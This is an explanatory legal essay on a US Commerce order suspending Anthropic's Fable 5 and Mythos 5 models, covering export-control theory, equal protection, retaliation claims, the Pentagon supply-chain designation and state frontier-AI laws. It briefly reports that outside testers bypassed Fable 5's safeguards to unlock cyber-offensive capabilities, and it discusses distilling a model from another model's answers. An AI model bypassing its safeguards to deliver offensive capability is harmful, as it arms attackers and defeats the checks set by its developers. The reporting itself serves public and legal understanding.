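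In export law, "technology" means information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, such as the plans needed to make a missile part. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified the items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supply the necessary information. The law firm adds that Commerce had not previously treated a whole model as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put certain model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration does not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

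The government can reasonably reply to the point about the list that section 744.22 applies to "any item subject to the EAR", so BIS can use it for a product that has no list entry. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the broader case that export controls have always reached software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein considers the weights a good fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself.

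If the weights are controlled and the exclusion for published software does not apply, the controls would restrict the foreign employees who work with the weights at Anthropic, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards. The controls would not restrict ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

### Whether using a model releases it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* covers cases where a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, and cases where somebody passes on the technology or code in speech or writing. Giving someone a password also counts, but only if it causes a release.

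Users of Fable 5, like users of any closed model, receive only answers and never see the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as an export, because it reveals nothing. BIS also issued advisory opinions on cloud-based programs in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown reads them as establishing that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

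Congress seemed to share this understanding. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled items. Together with the agency's own opinions, the bill is strong evidence that few people thought existing law covered a customer typing into a website. It does not prove that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

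One possible reply relies on distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Someone who collects enough answers from Fable 5 could reproduce some of its abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares the argument to reverse engineering. With much effort, a skilled person can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished program, yet the EAR do not treat handing over the finished program as a release of the source code. Distillation also requires many answers, so the argument may justify stopping an account that sends millions of questions, but it hardly explains barring a foreign nurse from sending a single question.

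Rozenshtein's own suggestion, that a model's output may itself be controlled technology, is better because it does not depend on the weights. If a model writes information necessary to develop or use controlled software for cyberattacks, and a foreign person reads it, the developer has plainly released that information. The method of delivery should not matter, since a consultant who emailed the same information to the same person might need a licence.

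This argument works only for dangerous answers, and most answers, such as a summary of a contract, are not information necessary for a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review also objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models rather than their outputs, and that an answer nobody has yet requested is only potential access. Rozenshtein says that to defend the whole ban, Commerce would have to argue that it needed to stop all foreign use as a precaution because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the harmful outputs. The legal question would then depend on how good the filters were, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

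Mayer Brown offers a compatible reading of the letter, in which BIS may have been trying to control the models' offensive capabilities without claiming authority over AI models in general. If so, a rule aimed at those capabilities would have been easier to defend than a ban on using the models at all.

The Treasury's sanctions cover some cloud services, for instance in its Russia programme, so US law does not generally bar regulating a service. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, which has its own limit on controlling informational materials, and Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce could rely on the Treasury's interpretation.

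### Whether a release is an export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export. Releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign user in the United States is also an export.

Object code is the version of a program that the computer runs, not the source code that programmers write. Under the exception, an American company can let a foreign employee in Texas run a controlled program without a deemed-export licence, as long as it does not show the employee the source code or other controlled technology. If Fable 5 is software, letting a foreign user in Texas run it seems to need no such licence either. The government therefore has to call the model "technology", but Lutnick never named the controlled item that would justify the term.

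Users abroad raise a different difficulty, because the model stays on its server when they use it. Reddie distinguishes possessing a technology from having access to what it can do. The government can reply that the model's answers leave the country, and a transmission "in any manner" is broad enough to include them. Again, this argument helps the government only if the answers are controlled.

The concept of a deemed export is largely settled. Congress appears to have accepted BIS's authority to define exports this way, according to Harvard Law Review, and companies have long needed licences before showing some controlled designs to foreign engineers. If using Fable 5 released controlled technology, the government would have little trouble treating that release as a deemed export.

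### Whether the provisions cover every foreign person

Section 744.22 covers the military intelligence of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries in two other groups, whose listed services include those of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A Canadian paralegal is outside these countries and presumably does not work for such an organisation.

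The best reply is that the section also covers the risk of "diversion". A Russian officer could use a front company in Dubai or somebody else's login in Toronto. If Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account, any foreign account might give him access. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

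But the same officer could use an American's login, which the order did not forbid. The section also contains the phrase "specific exports", which fits a shipment to a suspicious buyer much better than all use by all foreigners. The diversion argument is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the company knew their identities. According to Mayer Brown, a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds had no precedent.

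Lutnick's other authority, section 4817(b)(1), does not raise the same problem about countries. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security and is not limited to military intelligence. It expressly allows "interim controls", including informing one person that a licence is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

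The section allows controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", a process that involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and a period for public notice and comment. Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The text seems to require that the government identify the technology before imposing even an interim control. The government could argue that interim controls are useful precisely because they can come before a slow process ends, which is sensible as policy but doesn't seem to match the text. The section also requires the Secretary to consider end uses and end users when setting the level of control, which fits poorly with an order that treated all foreign users alike.

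Section 744.22 lets BIS act on a single notice, but only because of risks tied to military intelligence in certain countries. Section 4817 could justify a control on every country, but it seems to require a public process first. Citing both does not obviously let Commerce impose a control on every country on a single notice.

### The answers Congress received

Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, four House members, two from each party, raised several of these objections with Lutnick on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817, what facts supported the claim about military intelligence, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same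 capability. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to rescind the order and who would decide.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House budget hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said officials issuing "is informed" letters "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as they do for a licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that BIS had acted because of a phone call and said it had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him about BIS's own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

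Kessler's answer is convincing for section 744.22, which requires no consultation before BIS sends a notice. But it does not address section 4817, which sets up its own interagency process for identifying the technology. The House members had asked about that process.

Kessler was more direct about the future. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. White House officials call that path voluntary, but an under secretary was telling Congress that BIS could use export controls against a company that did not take it. That is closer to an explicit threat than anything reported about OpenAI's hold in June. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat,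 had complained in his opening statement that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23, while Anthropic was negotiating, its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

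Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, and that the model and its outputs were informational materials beyond the government's control. In the complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*, Legion said each day of the order disrupted its product and operations. The government could fairly question how a business had come to depend on Fable 5 so quickly, since the model had been available for only a little over three days before it went offline.

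Legion could trace its injury to the government more easily than the users in *Murthy v. Missouri* could, because Anthropic switched off Fable 5 under a written order and said so. The government could still answer that the order bound only Anthropic and did not forbid service to Americans, so Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to shut off everyone. That answer is less persuasive because the order did cover Legion's Canadian employees.

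There is no public sign that the court has ruled or that the case has ended. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which probably removed the need for an injunction and let the government argue that the case is moot, meaning that no live dispute remains. Legion could respond that a defendant does not normally escape a lawsuit just by stopping the challenged conduct, especially when it keeps the option of resuming it, as Lutnick did. If the judge still finds the case moot, no court will have decided whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export, and BIS could send another letter on the same theory.

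## Whether the government may single out one developer

On the night of the June order, Anthropic wrote that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that officials had acted against it alone, over a capability that other companies' models also had.

The complaint is that the order was unlawful because the government must treat like cases alike, and only Anthropic received an order even though rival models had the same capability as Fable 5.

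Only Anthropic received an order. The freeze did not apply to OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable capabilities, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Two weeks later officials persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but they did not order it to, and their request did not cover GPT-5.5, the model Anthropic had used for its comparison. The claims about equal capability and equal treatment are harder to establish.

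### The comparison with GPT-5.5

Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order. It said the researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find them without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. Her comment supports Anthropic's position, though she was stating an expectation rather than reporting a test result.

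The administration's side described a more serious finding. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, testers at Amazon and five other companies got past the restrictions on Fable 5 and could then use it for everything Mythos 5 could do in cybersecurity. If so, the minor flaws in the demonstration were only a sample of what an attacker could get, and GPT-5.5 might match that sample without matching everything Fable 5 can do once its safeguards are bypassed. Nobody has published evidence that would settle this, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

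A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust. Multiple sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June executive order. One official claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

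It is impossible to tell from unnamed sources who is right, but the dispute matters because a regulator may reasonably treat a company that refuses to fix a flaw differently from one that agrees to, even if their models are identical. The difficulty for Commerce is that it gave a different reason in its letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A slow response to a phone call has little to do with that risk, unless it left a dangerous flaw unfixed for longer.

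### Equal protection for a "class of one"

The Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court applies the guarantee to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment. Most cases concern groups, such as people of one race. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Court confirmed that one person can also bring a claim, as a "class of one".

Grace Olech asked her village to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, a right to use a strip of her land, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She believed officials resented an earlier lawsuit. The Court let her case proceed because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from others in the same situation without a rational basis.

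Anthropic could make a similar claim but would have trouble proving it, because frontier models differ in their abilities, their safeguards and who can use them, while water connections are much alike. The rational-basis test is also very lenient. The government wins if a reasonable official could have had a legitimate reason, even if nobody recorded it at the time. The government's lawyers could point out that Fable 5 was three days old and open to the general public, and that researchers had just reported a way past its safeguards.

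*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) makes such claims harder still. Anup Engquist, a state employee who lost her job, said her managers had arbitrarily treated her worse than her colleagues. The Court held that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims, because managing staff involves many subjective, individual judgements. It gave the example of a police officer who can stop only some drivers on a road where everybody is speeding. A driver who gets a ticket has no constitutional complaint merely because others were not stopped.

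*Engquist* was about the government as an employer, but Commerce was acting as a regulator when it wrote to Anthropic. Lower courts have disagreed about how far the decision reaches beyond employment. Still, deciding which technology threatens national security takes at least as much judgement as deciding which speeding car to stop, so a class-of-one claim against the June order would very probably fail.

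### The export statute's exemption from ordinary review

Administrative law comes closer to a general rule that officials must treat like cases alike. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, called treating like cases alike a fundamental norm of administrative procedure. An agency that treats like cases differently has to explain why.

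Commerce would have struggled under this test. A judge would have asked what distinguished Fable 5 from GPT-5.5 and looked for the answer in documents from the time of the decision. Officials gave several explanations in June, including foreign military intelligence, a flaw in the safeguards and the company's attitude. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed it was contrived.

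But Congress exempted export controls from this kind of review. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review do not apply to functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a judge to strike down the order simply because it was arbitrary. The argument that its rivals' models were equally capable would have been strongest in that kind of lawsuit.

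The exemption does not mention the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge his dismissal under the APA but could still bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly excluded them. An exporter can argue that the exemption likewise leaves its constitutional claims available.

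An exporter can also claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers Congress gave it. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that the export statute did not allow Commerce to put it on the Entity List for human rights reasons, in this case alleged forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show the clear violation that such a claim requires. The Supreme Court was equally strict in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), saying that a challenger must usually identify a specific prohibition that the agency ignored.

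A developer would use an *ultra vires* claim to argue that using a model is not an export. The argument is substantial, but a judge who found the statute unclear would probably have to side with Commerce. An exporter that disobeyed a letter could make the same argument in its defence if prosecuted, but few companies would risk criminal penalties to do so.

### Notice and a chance to answer

Due process normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away somebody's liberty or property. Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly.

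National security does not remove the requirement. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The same court applied the principle in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

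Anthropic would first have to show that it had lost a protected interest. Since *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about tea imports, courts have held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. But the company could point to its existing contracts with customers and the US shutdown that the order made unavoidable.

The government would reply that it had no time for a hearing. A newly reported flaw in a public model is a better reason for haste than officials often have. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, stopping Fable 5 that evening would have done little to protect anyone, and the government would find it harder to explain why Anthropic couldn't have had a day to answer. Even if Anthropic had won, it would probably have gotten only an explanation and a hearing. Commerce could have provided both and then reissued the same order to Anthropic alone.

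### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

An official may lawfully single out one company, but not because of what the company said. When Commerce sent its letter in June, Anthropic was already alleging in court that officials had singled it out for its speech.

The earlier dispute began over a contract. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that forbade using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the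 models without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) said that using one of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, against an American company appeared to be unprecedented. It listed Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei as the statute's earlier targets.

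Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. It won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after the social media posts. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable its models during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access models once the Pentagon had installed them. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic differed only in that officials did not trust it, which the memo attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

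Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the day after the designation, an under secretary wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That message is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin granted a permanent injunction, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

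A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describe its reasoning, which differs from Lin's on almost every point.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
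| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive by the supplier | Required, and the government showed none | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because the contract talks failed |
| Notice beforehand | Required, since nothing was urgent | Not required, since the Pentagon had to act quickly |
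| Result | Designation set aside | Designation remains in force |

Some of these differences come from the statutes. The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and that under § 4713 the outcome depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" together with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing terms officials dislike.

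The wording of the statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about speech, since both applied the same First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the two. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without any reprisal. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same history. Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for years without anyone calling the company a risk, but by late February the argument had become public. Her explanation fits the timing and the language of the posts better, though Hegseth's deadline, which he set before Amodei's public refusal, was about contract terms, and that supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation.

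On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

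### Retaliation and the June order

Anthropic could make the same retaliation claim about the export order. It would have to show that its speech was protected, that the order would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the order. The government would still win if it showed that it would have issued the order anyway.

Anthropic had certainly spoken out before the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei published an essay on June 10 calling for mandatory testing of frontier models. The order came two days later. A shutdown of the company's newest product would discourage almost anybody from speaking out. The administration said the order was unrelated to the earlier quarrels, but Hegseth undercut this in a post on X, recalling that his department had thrown Anthropic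 out of its building "forever" and saying every passing day proved it right.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 could help a retaliation claim even if it fell short of supporting an equal-protection claim. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), a case about retaliatory arrests, the Supreme Court considered it relevant whether police had arrested other people who behaved the same way but had not criticised them. If OpenAI's model could do what Fable 5 did, and OpenAI had not been publicly fighting the administration, a judge might question whether Fable 5's developer was treated differently because it had been.

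The other evidence suggests that the order was not retaliation. Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued it, and did so on the same Friday that Amazon's chief executive discussed the flaw with US officials, as The Irish Times reported. Within two weeks, officials had asked OpenAI for a similar hold. Commerce withdrew the order once Anthropic had repaired the safeguard and made its commitments, as one would expect if officials were worried about the safeguard. A court would probably reject the claim unless internal messages showed another motive. Lin had such evidence in the Pentagon case because officials had expressed their anger at Anthropic's public statements in the decision itself.

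### Laws that name a company

Congress can single out a company more openly than an agency can, by naming it in a statute. The main constitutional obstacle is the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that declare someone guilty and punish them without a trial. The ban applies only to legislatures, so Anthropic could not have used it against a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

A law that names one person does not violate the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder unless it also punishes that person. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of former president Richard Nixon's papers. It called him a legitimate "class of one" because his were the papers in danger of destruction. To decide whether a law punishes, courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment,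 and whether legislators meant to punish. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom Congress considered subversive.

Technology companies have found it hard to show that laws singling them out are punishment. In 2017, Congress barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, because it feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's deep access to the computers it protects. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that the law protected government networks and did not punish the company. Kaspersky had lost the federal government as a customer but could still sell to everyone else. The court did not require Congress to ban every risky supplier at once.

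Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, lost a similar case in Texas. A 2018 law stopped federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and its competitor ZTE, and from contracting with companies that relied on that equipment. In *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020), the district court found that the law went further than the Kaspersky ban but still served to protect federal networks and money. Huawei remained free to do business with the private sector.

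### TikTok v. Garland

Congress could not justify the TikTok law by the government's freedom to choose its own suppliers, because the law restricted what private citizens could use. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and its parent, ByteDance, is a Chinese company. In April 2024 Congress made it unlawful for American app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update apps controlled by a foreign adversary. The statute named TikTok and ByteDance and gave them 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to sell the American business to an owner outside Chinese control.

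Congress also let the president extend the law to other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only if they met certain criteria and only after a public notice and a report to Congress. The law applied to TikTok without any of these steps. TikTok complained that it had been singled out, and challenged the law as a restriction of free speech, a denial of equal protection and a bill of attainder.

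The D.C. Circuit rejected all of these claims in December 2024. On attainder, it relied on its reasoning in *Kaspersky*. It found that the law was meant to prevent future harm and that ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling the app, an option that people being punished don't usually have.

The Supreme Court took up only the free-speech claim. It heard the case on January 10, 2025, and upheld the law a week later without dissent. The justices assumed the law burdened speech and asked whether it served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They accepted that the government had an interest in stopping China from collecting sensitive data about millions of Americans. The government also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court based its decision on data collection.

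TikTok objected that other companies collected similar data. The justices answered that a speaker's special characteristic can justify treating it differently, and that TikTok's scale combined with its exposure to a foreign adversary was one. They added that Congress need not solve a whole problem at once. But they stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at a different speaker would have to be examined separately.

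Even a law that names one company depends on the executive's willingness to enforce it. After the judgment, TikTok went offline in the United States for only a few hours. After taking office, President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law while a sale was under discussion. In September 2025 he approved a plan that left ByteDance with less than 20% of the American business.

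A law that named Anthropic would be harder to defend than the TikTok law, because Anthropic is an American company with American rivals that make similar products. Congress would need to point to some other special characteristic, such as a capability that only Anthropic's model had. It would also have to rewrite the law whenever a competitor caught up, which in 2026 could happen in a few weeks.

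### Acting against one firm first

Other companies have complained, as Anthropic does, that the government singled them out. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Moog, a car parts maker, to stop charging competing customers different prices. Moog asked the courts to suspend the order until its rivals faced the same one, since it would otherwise lose business to them. The Supreme Court refused, reasoning that an agency has limited staff and knows its industry, so it may decide whom to pursue first unless it clearly abuses its discretion. In *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967), the Court sided with the commission again, but warned that it could not arbitrarily destroy one of many lawbreakers in an industry.

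These cases fit the June order only partly. Moog's rivals were already subject to the law Moog had broken, and the commission could proceed against them next. Anthropic had broken no export rule before June 12, and the letter created a duty that its competitors did not have. This makes it more important that Commerce can justify starting with Anthropic.

The government could justify singling out one developer for a few weeks, because Fable 5 was new and widely available and had a reported flaw to repair. That explanation would have become less convincing with each month that equally capable models stayed on sale. Because of the export exemption, courts would not ordinarily review the explanation for arbitrariness. It could still matter in a retaliation case, where officials would have to show that they would have acted even without the developer's speech. They would struggle to show this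 if their agency had never compared the models.

Anthropic's position is weaker if Commerce acts again. Anthropic made promises to get the order lifted, and if officials decide it has broken one, they can cite that as a difference from OpenAI and Google that has nothing to do with its models or opinions.

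## Rules that bind every developer above a threshold

The June order bound Anthropic because Lutnick addressed it to Anthropic. Legislators can instead impose the same duties on every developer that meets set criteria. A company then comes under the rule through something it does, such as training a larger model, and can check in advance whether the rule applies. Letters to single companies do not provide that certainty, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) warned that BIS's growing use of them leaves the rules open to sudden reversals.

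A class can still be very small. California wrote its definitions to reach a "select set of developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A legislature could even write a description that only one company fits. If the law imposed punishment, leaving out the company's name would not save it, because in *Lovett* the Supreme Court applied the ban on bills of attainder to easily identifiable groups as well as named people. A threshold should be judged by whether it also covers competitors once they catch up.

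### What the state laws measure

California passed SB 53, the first of three state laws on frontier developers, in September 2025. The law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), and a frontier developer as any person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

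The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definitions. An earlier version defined large developers by computing power too. Legislators replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue therefore avoids the heavier duties, however large its models are.

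Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). They modeled the bill on California's act and kept its $500 million threshold (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

These thresholds are based on computing power and revenue, which a developer can estimate before training and outsiders can roughly check. California's legislature told the officials who review the definitions each year to favour ones that developers can apply before training and that others can verify. The classified threshold in the June executive order measures what a model can do, so a developer can't know the result until it has a model to test.

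A computing threshold can miss capable models, because some may need much less computing power to train. DeepSeek reported training its influential V3 model, which underlies R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of California's threshold. V3 dates from 2024, and newer models are larger.

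### What the state laws require

In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

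Neither act lets officials stop a release. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, but it may publish the report with the model, and nobody has to approve either one.

Both states give some legal force to a developer's own promises, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it promised not to release a model without certain safeguards and then released one without them, the attorney general could sue for a penalty. The developer can avoid this liability by promising less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main public set of safety commitments.

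A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, according to the amending bill published by the New York State Senate. This requirement resembles a licence, but the state office that receives the statement does not assess the model. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

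Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the act and its own framework. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An annual audit can expose a careless release, but probably only after the model is out.

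| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Follows California's approach |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
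| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation |
| Power to block a release | No | No | No |

The source for the Illinois penalty is Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, written before the governor signed the bill. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a customer or competitor could not sue over a missing report.

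### Whether a Chinese developer counts

California's definition of a developer does not depend on where the company is. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which seems to include publishing weights for download. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If a bank in Manhattan runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the model is operating in New York even if Z.ai sells nothing there.

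Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". This reading fits the laws' wording, though a court might hesitate to apply a state law to a company whose only connection with the state is a file on a public website.

The rules cover a Chinese company only if it exceeds the thresholds. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Zhipu reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan, or less than $50 million. Unless its revenue has grown more than tenfold since then, it is not a large developer. DeepSeek's status is less clear because affiliates' revenue counts, and the hedge fund High-Flyer could be an affiliate if the same people control both companies.

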